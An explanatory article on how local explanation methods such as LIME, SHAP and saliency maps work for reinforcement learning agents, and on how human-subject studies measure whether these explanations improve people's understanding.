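# How well people understand LIME and other local explanations of machine learning agents

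## Agents, local explanations and tests of understanding

A local explanation identifies which parts of the input mattered for one decision by a machine learning model and, usually, how much each part mattered. The best-known kinds are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one around a single input, and saliency maps, which colour the important parts of an image or grid. Researchers developed both for classifiers, programs that assign an input to a category such as "cat" or "spam". They later applied them to agents, programs that repeatedly observe a situation and choose an action, such as a move in a game, a driving manoeuvre or advice to a person. Experiments test whether people understand an agent better after seeing such an explanation, and describing these experiments requires a few terms from reinforcement learning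 and psychology.

### A taxi on a grid

*ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studied advice to taxi drivers in a city of 20 by 20 cells. Each step stands for ten minutes, so a nine-hour shift lasts 54 steps. In one step the taxi can stay where it is or move up to two cells horizontally, vertically or diagonally. It earns 10 points for dropping off a passenger and loses 1 for every step it drives without one.

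The points are the rewards. The state is the information the agent has at a given step: the taxi's position and, for each cell, the number of available taxis and a forecast of pick-up requests, more than 800 numbers in total. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without a good policy and improves it by trial and reward.

A good policy collects as much reward as possible over the whole shift. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, define this total, the return, in a form that one can write out as

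Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

up to the last step. Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the taxi drives two steps empty, carries a passenger for one step and completes the trip on the next. Up to that drop-off the return is −1 − 0.9 + 0 + 7.29, or 5.39. If the passenger had been five empty steps away, the same sum would come to 1.22.

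A Q-value is the agent's estimate of such a return for one action in one state, on the assumption that the agent takes that action now and keeps to its policy afterwards. If driving north-east has a Q-value of 5.39 and driving south has one of 1.22, an agent that always takes the highest Q-value drives north-east. The estimates start out poor. In Q-learning, a standard training method, the agent corrects them after every step by a rule that Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives as

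Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state, and α the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Say the estimate for driving north-east stands at 5.0, the step costs 1 point, and the best Q-value in the next state is 7.0. This experience suggests a value of −1 + 0.9 × 7.0, or 5.3. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 5.03.

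A table of Q-values works only for small problems. For a state of 800 numbers, a neural network has to approximate the Q-values or produce the action directly. The policy is then encoded in the network's weights, and a driver can't tell from them why the taxi should go north-east.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation of the taxi agent covers one step. For example, the agent picked north-east in this cell at this hour mainly because of the requests forecast around the station. A global explanation describes the agent's behaviour across many situations, using something such as a decision tree that imitates the policy or a video of the agent in selected states.

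The difference matters less for a classifier, because each of its decisions is complete in itself. A person can compare the label on a photograph with the photograph. An agent's action serves rewards that come later. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, stress that training optimises the cumulative reward over a whole episode, so a person debugging an agent needs to know what its individual actions are for. The taxi may drive north-east to fetch a passenger near the station, or to be close to the station when the evening trains arrive, and the same heatmap fits both plans.

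People might still come to understand an agent globally from many local explanations. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues assumed this in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They explained an agent's 14 decisions one at a time, then asked people how the agent worked in general. Their game was short enough to show every decision, but in a longer task someone has to choose which states to explain, as Septon and colleagues point out in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). For example, a random sample of a taxi's shift would contain many steps where almost any move would be acceptable. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which Septon and colleagues used, extracts the states it rates as important and shows them as short videos.

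Global explanations that show only selected states can also hide differences between agents. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), two agents of very different ability can look alike in HIGHLIGHTS videos if they act alike in the important states.

### Feature attributions and saliency maps

A feature attribution scores each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or the number of requests in a cell, by how much the feature counted for or against a decision. A saliency map shows these scores as a heatmap over the image or grid.

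There are three main ways to compute the scores. Perturbation methods, such as LIME, change part of the input and record how the output changes. For example, if removing the requests near the station lowers the Q-value of driving north-east from 5.4 to 2.1, those requests get a high score. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output would change in response to a tiny change in each input feature. Relevance propagation passes the output's value back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the units that contributed to it, until it reaches the input. Perturbation methods work with any kind of model because they need only its inputs and outputs, while the other two need access to the network's interior.

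All of these methods show where the influences on a decision are and how strong they are. Many saliency maps show only the strength of an influence, not its direction, so a bright patch over the station could mean either that the requests there attract the taxi or that the crowd of other taxis puts it off. Even a map with separate colours for and against a decision doesn't show what the agent stands to gain.

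*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out two requirements for such a map to help anyone. The map must reflect what drives the model, a property researchers call faithfulness, fidelity or correctness, and people must draw the right conclusions from it. Computational tests can estimate faithfulness, but finding out what people conclude requires a study with human participants.

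### How researchers measure understanding

A person's mental model of an agent is what they believe about how it works. Researchers have to infer it from what people do, write or report after seeing an explanation, and many don't do so. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, of which only 16 included a user study. Saulières counts 55 papers out of 238 that compared their explanations with those of another method.

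The most common objective test is forward simulation. A participant looks at a state and an explanation and predicts what the agent will do next, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Researchers can easily check the answers by running the policy. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) lists several drawbacks, including that participants may find the action easy to guess and that one correct prediction in a task of several hundred actions reveals little about the agent's larger plan. The test also can't be used with explanations that contain the answer.

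Gyevnar and Towers recommend adding a group that sees no explanation. Anyone who can see the requests on the map will predict a good share of the taxi's moves without one, so only the improvement over that share can be attributed to the explanation.

People can also predict an agent's decisions correctly while misunderstanding how it makes them. If a taxi agent weighs requests against the number of rival taxis, someone who thinks it always heads for the nearest crowd will still predict its moves correctly, except where the two rules lead to different moves. In a study by Baer and colleagues, some participants accurately predicted a simulated classifier's decisions but described the wrong pattern behind them.

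Asking people to describe the agent's method can reveal such errors. Anderson and colleagues had participants write down the steps in the agent's approach, and graded the answers against the concepts that the designers wanted the agent to follow, for example that it should attack enemies rather than friends. This is laborious, because researchers must read and code every answer. The grade also depends partly on how well a participant writes, and Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that people cannot always express everything they understand. A grading key that comes from the designers can also be wrong, because they may not know what the agent learned, especially if it is a neural network.

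How well people describe a system may not match how well they predict or control it. Hoffman and colleagues cite an older study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. They advise using more than one method to test understanding.

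In some tests, participants see two agents, with explanations, and pick the better one. Developers and buyers face a similar choice, and the test can show whether an explanation reveals a flaw that isn't apparent from the agent's score. But the measure is coarse, because guessing is right half the time and participants may choose correctly just from watching the agents play. A correct choice also doesn't show that the participant could predict either agent's next move.

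In the remaining objective test, participants pick an agent's goal from a list. Researchers train several agents in the same environment with different reward functions. For example, one taxi might earn points for completing trips and another for keeping away from other taxis. The right answer is indisputable because the reward function determines it. The test also covers the agent's long-run aims, which forward simulation largely misses. Septon and colleagues used a related test, in which participants rank the kinds of reward by their priority for the agent.

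This test requires training and describing an extra agent for every goal on the list, and again the explanation must not reveal the answer. Scores also depend on which goals are listed. If two goals lead to the same driving for most of the shift, even a good explanation of one step may not distinguish them. A person who names the goal correctly may still be unable to predict even one turn.

All of this is more work than asking people whether they understood. The standard questionnaire for that purpose is the explanation satisfaction scale of Hoffman and colleagues, who define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Participants rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly):

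- they understand from the explanation how the system works;
- the explanation is satisfying;
- it has sufficient detail;
- it seems complete;
- it tells them how to use the system;
- it is useful to their goals;
- it shows them how accurate the system is;
- it lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Less evidence supports the scale than its wide use suggests. Thirty-five practitioners at a meeting sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, judged whether each item was essential or useful. Hoffman and colleagues dropped a ninth item, about irrelevant details, that many found confusing. Answers to the different items agree well, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency, normally at most 1) of 0.86.

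Eight volunteers tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones by rating explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control, some of them deliberately poor. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The higher average should be impossible, because eight items worth up to five points each add up to at most 40. Either the volunteers used a different version of the scale or the figures contain an error.

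The same team, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, published a journal version of its measures as *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). Researchers still use the scale, for instance in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), a study of local and global explanations.

Even a perfectly validated satisfaction scale would measure only how people feel about an explanation. Those feelings matter because people are unlikely to adopt an explanation they dislike. But a participant can be satisfied with an explanation and still be wrong about the agent, so high ratings alone are weak evidence of understanding. Gyevnar and Towers warn that strong incorrect beliefs about an agent may leave users worse off than having no explanation.

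### Workload

Reading an explanation takes effort, and may take a lot of it for a small gain in understanding. Anderson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cognitive load. Intrinsic load is the effort inherent in the problem, here working out how the taxi decides. Germane load is the effort of learning what the explanation contains and applying it. Extraneous load is effort that doesn't help solve the problem, such as searching for missing information or switching between several heatmaps to find the one that matters. Because attention is limited, extraneous load leaves less of it for thinking about the agent.

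Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. NASA now calls it the gold standard for subjective workload. It has six dimensions. Mental demand covers thinking, deciding, remembering and searching; physical demand covers bodily activity; and temporal demand is time pressure. Effort is how hard people had to work to reach their level of performance, performance is how successful they think they were, and frustration covers irritation, stress and discouragement.

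Participants mark each dimension on a line of 20 intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. The performance line runs from good to poor, so a high rating is bad, as on the other dimensions. In the full procedure in NASA's manual, participants then see all 15 pairs of dimensions and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A dimension's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

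A participant might rate mental demand 80, effort 60, frustration 50, temporal demand 40, performance 30 and physical demand 5, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted ratings add up to 900, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a workload score of 60. A plain average of the six ratings would be about 44, because it would count physical demand, which hardly matters when reading heatmaps, as much as the other five.

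The six dimensions do not correspond to the three kinds of load. A high rating for mental demand may come from careful study of a useful explanation or from a struggle with a confusing layout. Comparing groups that do the same task with different explanations helps somewhat, since the intrinsic load should be about equal, but a difference in ratings may still come from germane load, extraneous load or both. The ratings also depend on how each person judges workload. NASA's instructions to participants mention that some people think the workload must have been low if they performed well.

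Many studies record how long people take to answer, either alongside the questionnaire or in place of it. Time is easy to measure and doesn't require people to introspect. Gyevnar and Towers accept it as a proxy for cognitive load but call it very noisy. It is also ambiguous, because people can answer quickly when they understand immediately or when they give up, and slowly when they are confused or thinking carefully. Towers and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the total time people spent on the questions and the accuracy of their answers.

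## LIME: how it explains one decision, and its first tests on people

A neural network may follow rules too complicated to write down and still respond in a simple way to small changes in a particular input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, based LIME on this possibility. Their algorithm changes an input thousands of times, records the model's output each time, and fits a short weighted sum to the results, with the weights serving as the explanation.

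### The algorithm

LIME first describes the input using features that a person can understand. For a text, these interpretable features are the words, each present or absent. For an image, they are superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), each visible or greyed out. The model may use less readable features, such as raw pixel values. In the original input, every interpretable feature is present or visible.

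The program then generates perturbed samples. For each one, it switches off a random selection of features, converts the result back into a form the model accepts, and records the model's output, which for a classifier is the probability of the class in question. The time this takes depends mainly on how fast the model runs. In 2016, running 5,000 samples through a large random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) took under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining how Google's Inception network classified one image took about ten minutes.

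A sample that differs little from the original input is more informative about this decision than one with most of the input missing. LIME therefore gives each sample z a weight for its proximity to the original input x:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a measure of distance, and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows.

The last step fits a surrogate model g to the weighted samples. LIME looks for the g that minimises

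L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where f is the model and z′ is the sample written as a list of ones and zeros. L is the local loss: it adds up the squared differences between model and surrogate, and nearby samples count most. Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the standard version, g is a constant plus one weight for each feature that is on, and Ω is zero if at most K features have a weight and infinite if more do. Trying every possible set of K features would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits the weights of the selected features by ordinary least squares.

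K limits how many features the reader sees. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest it could be as large as the user can handle, but they fixed it at 6 or 10 in their tests with texts and left other values to future work.

### Two agents that go north

Suppose LIME has to explain why an agent in a maze game goes north. The two interpretable features are that a pellet lies to the north and that the ghost is far away, and both are on in the current state. The table shows the probability of going north for two agents and the surrogate's prediction for each. Switching off a feature halves the proximity weight, and all four combinations are equally common in the samples.

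| Pellet north | Ghost far away | Proximity weight | Additive agent | Its surrogate | Cautious agent | Its surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| yes | no | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| no | yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| no | no | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.26 |

For the additive agent, the surrogate is 0.2 + 0.6 × pellet + 0.1 × ghost. It matches all four probabilities exactly, and a reader would be right to conclude that the pellet matters six times as much as the ghost.

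The cautious agent goes north only if there is a pellet and the ghost is far away. No weighted sum can express that rule. The closest fit gives each feature a weight of about 0.53, with a constant of −0.26, so with both features off the surrogate predicts a negative probability, which is impossible. A reader would naturally take the pellet and the distant ghost for two separate reasons of equal strength, and expect the probability of going north to fall to about 0.9 − 0.53 = 0.37 when the ghost comes close. It actually falls to 0.1, whether or not there is a pellet. The reader could therefore wrongly fear that this agent would run into ghosts to reach pellets.

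Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear near the input. They propose estimating how well the surrogate fits the samples and showing that estimate to the user. This would give little warning for the cautious agent, because R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces, is 0.80 with the samples weighted.

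Their own test of faithfulness would not detect the problem either. They trained simple classifiers on product reviews so that each decision used at most ten words, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words. But an explanation of the cautious agent would score 100% on this test because it names both features, even though it is wrong about how they combine.

Mathematical analysis supports the same division between easy and hard cases. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that with enough samples LIME's weights for a linear model are proportional to the model's own, and that LIME ignores features the model doesn't use. For models that divide the inputs into regions, such as decision trees, they found artefacts in LIME's explanations that may mislead.

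### SHAP

The proximity weights in LIME are a rule of thumb, and different ones would give the cautious agent's features different scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) as a more principled alternative. It also assigns one number to each feature, but takes the numbers from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. A feature's value is the change it makes when it joins the features already present, averaged over every order of joining:

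φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other features, and M is the number of features. For the cautious agent, the pellet adds nothing if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins after the distant ghost, so its value is the average, 0.4. The ghost's value is also 0.4. Together with the base probability of 0.1, they add up to the agent's probability of 0.9, whereas LIME's sum is 0.81. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values guarantee this match along with two other properties: an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature never loses credit when its contribution grows. LIME's regression also produces Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces the proximity weights with a particular set of other weights. But a reader who sees 0.4 and 0.4 will expect a probability of 0.5 when the ghost comes close, which is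 further from the true value of 0.1 than what a reader of LIME's explanation will expect.

Lundberg and Lee described one simple scoring rule to 30 online workers and another to 52, and asked them to divide the credit for a result. The most common answers agreed better with SHAP than with LIME. The workers already knew the rule, so the test can't show whether SHAP helps anyone discover one.

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) call this computation an obstacle to explaining agents and offer an approximation in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*. According to Saulières, researchers use SHAP mainly on classifiers, and those who apply it to policies often compute it for every state of an episode to see which features matter overall.

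### From classifiers to policies

LIME can be applied to an agent unchanged, with the state as the input and the agent's chosen action as the class. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) applies it this way to agents in six Pac-Man levels and five driving environments. In the smaller Pac-Man levels, the state is a list of 69 numbers, including the distances to the ghosts, the direction of the nearest pellet and whether a wall blocks each direction.

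A distance has no obvious "off" position, so the version of LIME for tabular data draws new values instead. It draws numerical values from around the current value and categorical values, such as directions, from a training set. Tappler and colleagues divided the values of each numerical feature into ten ranges. LIME then produced a set of weights for each available action, including those the agent rejected.

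They added these weights up over many states and used the totals to guide a program that searches for if-then rules, but did not show the weights to anyone. One resulting rule is to go north if the nearest pellet is north, the second ghost is west, and no wall blocks the way north or west. Many local explanations thus contributed to a partial global one. The team extended such rules to the other directions and made the agents obey the rules that helped, which raised the average score on the small level from about 1,024 to 1,269. The rules evidently captured something useful, but the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from LIME, and they measured reward rather than human understanding.

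For tabular data, LIME's usual sampling method ignores how features depend on each other, which *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists among several limitations. In Pac-Man, it could produce a state in which the nearest pellet is both north and south. The agent never meets such a state in play, but LIME still uses the agent's response to it when fitting the explanation.

### LIME on Atari screens

Many game-playing agents take the screen image as input, and for these agents LIME works with superpixels. Someone has to choose the algorithm that draws the superpixels. Two common choices, SLIC and Quickshift, both group pixels by colour and position.

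*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared LIME with four other perturbation methods on agents that play Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. Occlusion Sensitivity slides a plain patch across the screen, Noise Sensitivity blurs small circles, and RISE applies random masks. SARFA, designed for agents, is meant to isolate effects on the chosen action. The benchmark measured faithfulness by computer and involved no participants.

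Its main test starts from a screen with all pixels hidden or scrambled. It restores 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the screen), starting with those the saliency map ranks as most important, and tracks the agent's output for the action it originally chose. If the map ranks the right pixels highest, the output recovers early and the area under its curve is large.

These agents output a Q-value, which makes a saliency map harder to interpret. Part of a Q-value reflects how good the situation is whatever the agent does. The score display on an Atari screen is a good indicator of that, so a map can highlight it even though it gives no reason to go left rather than right. Huber and colleagues therefore ran the test twice, once with the Q-value and once with the advantage, which is how much the action's value exceeds the state's general value. The table shows results for LIME with SLIC superpixels,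 two of its rivals and a map of random values, averaged over 1,000 states per game, with the test starting from a black screen. Higher scores are better, but they can only be compared within a row.

| Game and output | LIME | Occlusion Sensitivity | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 2.47 | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 0.67 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 6.12 | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 |
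| Breakout, advantage | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 3.25 | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.26 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

LIME beats the random map in every row and does best in Breakout, although results there vary greatly from state to state. For the advantage, which is closer to what people mean by the reason for a move, SARFA is clearly ahead in the other three games.

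These results depend heavily on the black starting screen. When Huber and colleagues started from random noise instead, the same LIME maps scored below the random map in five of the eight comparisons. LIME removes a superpixel by painting it black, so it finds the regions where this change affects the agent. Black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so painting an object black is a fair imitation of deleting it, but this may not hold in a game with a bright background. The other methods depended similarly on the kind of perturbation they used.

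The benchmark also checked whether the maps depend on what the agent has learned. The researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the new maps with the original. A faithful map should change a great deal. LIME passed on two measures of similarity but did poorly on a third, which responds to edges. The poor result probably has a harmless cause. LIME uses the same superpixels for a given screen before and after the weights are replaced, so their outlines stay the same even when their scores change.

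LIME was the slowest of the five methods. A single map took up to 34 seconds with one method of drawing superpixels, but never more than four seconds with SLIC. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also gives the amount of computation LIME requires as a reason for not using it on such agents.

### Different explanations from different runs

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same decision can produce different explanations. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran it 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 samples per run and five features in each explanation. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order changed. Part of this instability comes from Lasso, which tends to select irrelevant features when several candidates are nearly tied.

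Larger samples help, but nobody knows in advance how large they must be. Zhou and colleagues added a statistical test that runs when LIME is about to add a feature to the explanation. If the feature's lead over the runner-up is so small that it isn't likely to hold in a fresh set of samples, the program draws more samples and starts again. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that the samples differ between runs unless the seed of the random number generator is fixed. Fixing the seed is simpler than adding a test and makes the output repeatable, but the explanation is still one of several that LIME could have given.

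Taking more samples also doesn't determine what "off" should mean. In experiments in *GLIME* (2023), LIME named different features as the most influential when the missing parts were replaced with different values, even with more than 2,000 samples. When two of the resulting lists were compared, the share of all listed features that appeared in both stayed below 0.7 on average.

For images, the consistency of LIME's explanations depends heavily on how the image is divided into superpixels. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran LIME repeatedly on a classifier of scanned documents and compared how the runs ranked the regions of each page. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.43 with Quickshift, 0.79 with SLIC and 0.98 with a plain four-by-four grid. With more regions, LIME has to estimate more weights from the same number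 of samples, so the estimates are noisier.

Large regions can also hide a small object by merging it with its surroundings. The document classifier often relied on identification codes printed on the pages, a shortcut that would fail on documents without them. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages. When they used the outlines of the printed text as LIME's regions, the code ranked as the most important region on 15 pages. When they used SLIC instead, the code ranked in the top five on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. The ball in Breakout could be hidden in the same way, although Huber and colleagues tuned the superpixels for each segmentation method and used quite small ones, about 200 per screen.

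This instability is a practical problem for a person trying to understand an agent. If the highlighted region moves between two similar states, a person who sees only one map for each state can't tell whether the agent based its decision on something different or LIME drew different samples.

### Three tests with people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people in three experiments. All of them used classifiers, and none involved an agent.

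In one experiment, participants chose the better of two classifiers that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. The original classifier had learned to use accidental clues such as the header word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training texts, almost all of them about atheism. The researchers trained the other classifier after removing many such clues from the data by hand. On held-out messages from the same groups, the original classifier looked better, with an accuracy of 94.0% against 88.6%. On a new collection of 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%, while the classifier trained on the cleaned data reached 69.0%.

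The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six documents with explanations of up to six words from both classifiers, side by side, and picked the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. There were four groups of 100 participants, one for each combination of explanation method and document selection. The explanations came either from LIME or from a "greedy" baseline, which removes the most influential words one after another until the prediction changes. The documents were chosen either at random or by submodular pick, an algorithm that does roughly for a classifier what HIGHLIGHTS does for an agent. It chooses documents whose explanations together cover many important words with little repetition.

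Most participants in all four groups chose correctly. LIME did better than the greedy baseline with both ways of selecting documents, and submodular pick improved the results considerably. The selection of decisions therefore mattered, as well as the way they were explained. No group saw the documents without explanations, so the experiment shows that LIME beats a weaker explanation but not how much either adds to reading the texts. To choose correctly, participants also needed only to recognise that "Posting" is irrelevant to religion.

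In the second experiment, similar workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each looked at ten documents with ten highlighted words each and marked words that the classifier should not use. Ten people did this in the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, without the words that person had marked. In the second round, five new people worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, which produced 50 more. In the third, five more people worked on each of those 50, which produced 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average.

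Accuracy on the new web pages rose, and it rose more when submodular pick had selected the documents. People removed about 200 words along each path with submodular pick and 157 with random selection. They also agreed well with each other, since 174 of the 200 words were each marked by at least half of them. This is good evidence that people without training can use LIME's output. But both conditions used LIME, so the comparison measures the effect of how the documents were chosen. A person could also delete a header word without any idea of how the classifier weighs the other words.

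The best-known of the three experiments used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The 27 participants, all graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning, first saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions. Two predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The participants wrote down whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's superpixels and answered again.

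| Participants (of 27) who | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

Three judges read the answers and decided by majority whether a student had mentioned the snow. This experiment comes closer to testing a mental model than the other two, because the students had to say what the classifier used. But the students all saw the pictures and heard the questions twice, so some might have noticed the snow the second time without any help. Measuring how many would have required a group that saw the plain pictures again.

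The flaw was also easy for LIME to show, because snow fills a large part of a picture, superpixels mark it well, and anyone can see that it isn't part of the animal. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves give an example that LIME would miss. A model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro" reacts to the colour of the whole image, which no set of visible or hidden patches can represent.

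## Breakout: spotting a flawed agent with saliency maps

The wolf-and-husky experiment planted a flaw in a classifier and tested whether an explanation would reveal it. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar test on agents that play Breakout, a game in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One agent relied on the ball, paddle and bricks. Another read the right move from dots the researchers had added to the screen. Students judged which agent had the more robust strategy, first from plain videos and then from the same videos with saliency maps.

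### Blurring the screen patch by patch

The agent's network has two kinds of output, the actor and the critic. The actor gives each action a number called a logit, and a final step turns the logits into action probabilities. The critic estimates the future reward from the current situation.

Greydanus and colleagues test whether a spot on the screen matters by blurring it and measuring how much these outputs change. They object to covering regions with a single colour, as LIME does, because a plain patch adds information as well as removing it. For example, a grey square might make a classifier more confident that a picture contains an elephant. Blurring the ball, by contrast, only makes its exact position uncertain.

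For a point (i, j) in a frame I, the altered frame is

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A,

where A is a blurred copy of the whole frame and M is a mask with one value per pixel. The mask is strongest at (i, j) and fades to almost nothing about 15 pixels away, so only the area around the point becomes blurred. The saliency of the point is

S(i, j) = ½ Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²,

where zₐ is the logit of action a for the original frame, z′ₐ is its logit for the altered frame, and the sum runs over all actions. The program repeats this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 points on a frame of 80 by 80 pixels, and interpolates between them. It adds the resulting map to the frame in blue. The same calculation with the critic's estimate produces a second map, in red.

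Because the formula counts changes to every action's logit, a spot can light up without affecting the agent's choice of action. Suppose the logits for left, stay and right are 2, 0 and 0. If blurring the ball lowers the logit for left to 1, the probability of going left falls from 79% to 58%, and the ball's saliency is 0.5. If blurring another spot raises all three logits by 1, the probabilities stay the same, but that spot's saliency is 1.5.

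Huber and colleagues, who call the blur method Noise Sensitivity, found evidence of this weakness in their benchmark. The method's maps changed relatively little when they randomised the network's output layer, even though that layer influences the decision most. Painting the circles black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Calculating saliency from the chosen action alone, a principle SARFA also follows, made the maps depend much more on what the network had learned.

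### An agent that reads hints

To create the flawed agent, Greydanus and colleagues added a pattern of "hint pixels" at the top of each frame to show which action a strong "expert" agent preferred. They then trained a new agent to predict the expert's moves. They called this agent "overfit" because it could succeed by reading the hints instead of learning the game. They trained a "control" agent the same way, but gave its hint pixels random values, which made them useless.

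After three million frames, both kinds of agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference between them in Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, the three games tested. The experiment also tested the maps themselves, since the researchers knew in advance where the useful information was. They don't report removing the hints to confirm that the overfit agent would then fail. Greydanus and colleagues call the example contrived in the 2017 workshop version of the paper.

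### Thirty-one students

The participants were 31 students at Oregon State University. Greydanus (2017) describes them in a blog post about the work as engineering students with little or no experience of Atari games and deep reinforcement learning. They watched a video of each agent playing Breakout and answered multiple-choice questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. The table shows which agent they thought had the more robust strategy. The student numbers were calculated from the published percentages.

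| Answer | Without saliency | With saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% (11) | 58.1% (18) |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% (15) | 25.8% (8) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |

The students also said what visual information each agent mainly used. Without saliency maps, 67.7% named the ball for the overfit agent and 41.9% named it for the control agent, although the two videos looked nearly identical. With the maps, 67.7% said that the overfit agent used the hint pixels. The share naming the ball for the control agent fell to 32.3%. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the maps also highlighting the paddle and bricks.

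Twenty-one students recognised that the overfit agent used the hint pixels, but only 18 chose the control agent as more robust. At least three students therefore saw what the overfit agent was using without concluding that it was less robust than the control agent.

The improvement from 11 to 18 correct answers is promising but may not be statistically significant. Greydanus and colleagues give only totals, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many students changed their answers in each direction. If seven switched to the correct answer and none switched away, a result this lopsided would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. If nine switched to it and two switched away, the totals would be the same, but the probability would be about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

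As in the husky experiment, some of the change could also come from students taking a second look. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because those who switched generally wrote that they did so after seeing that Agent 1 attended to "the green dots".

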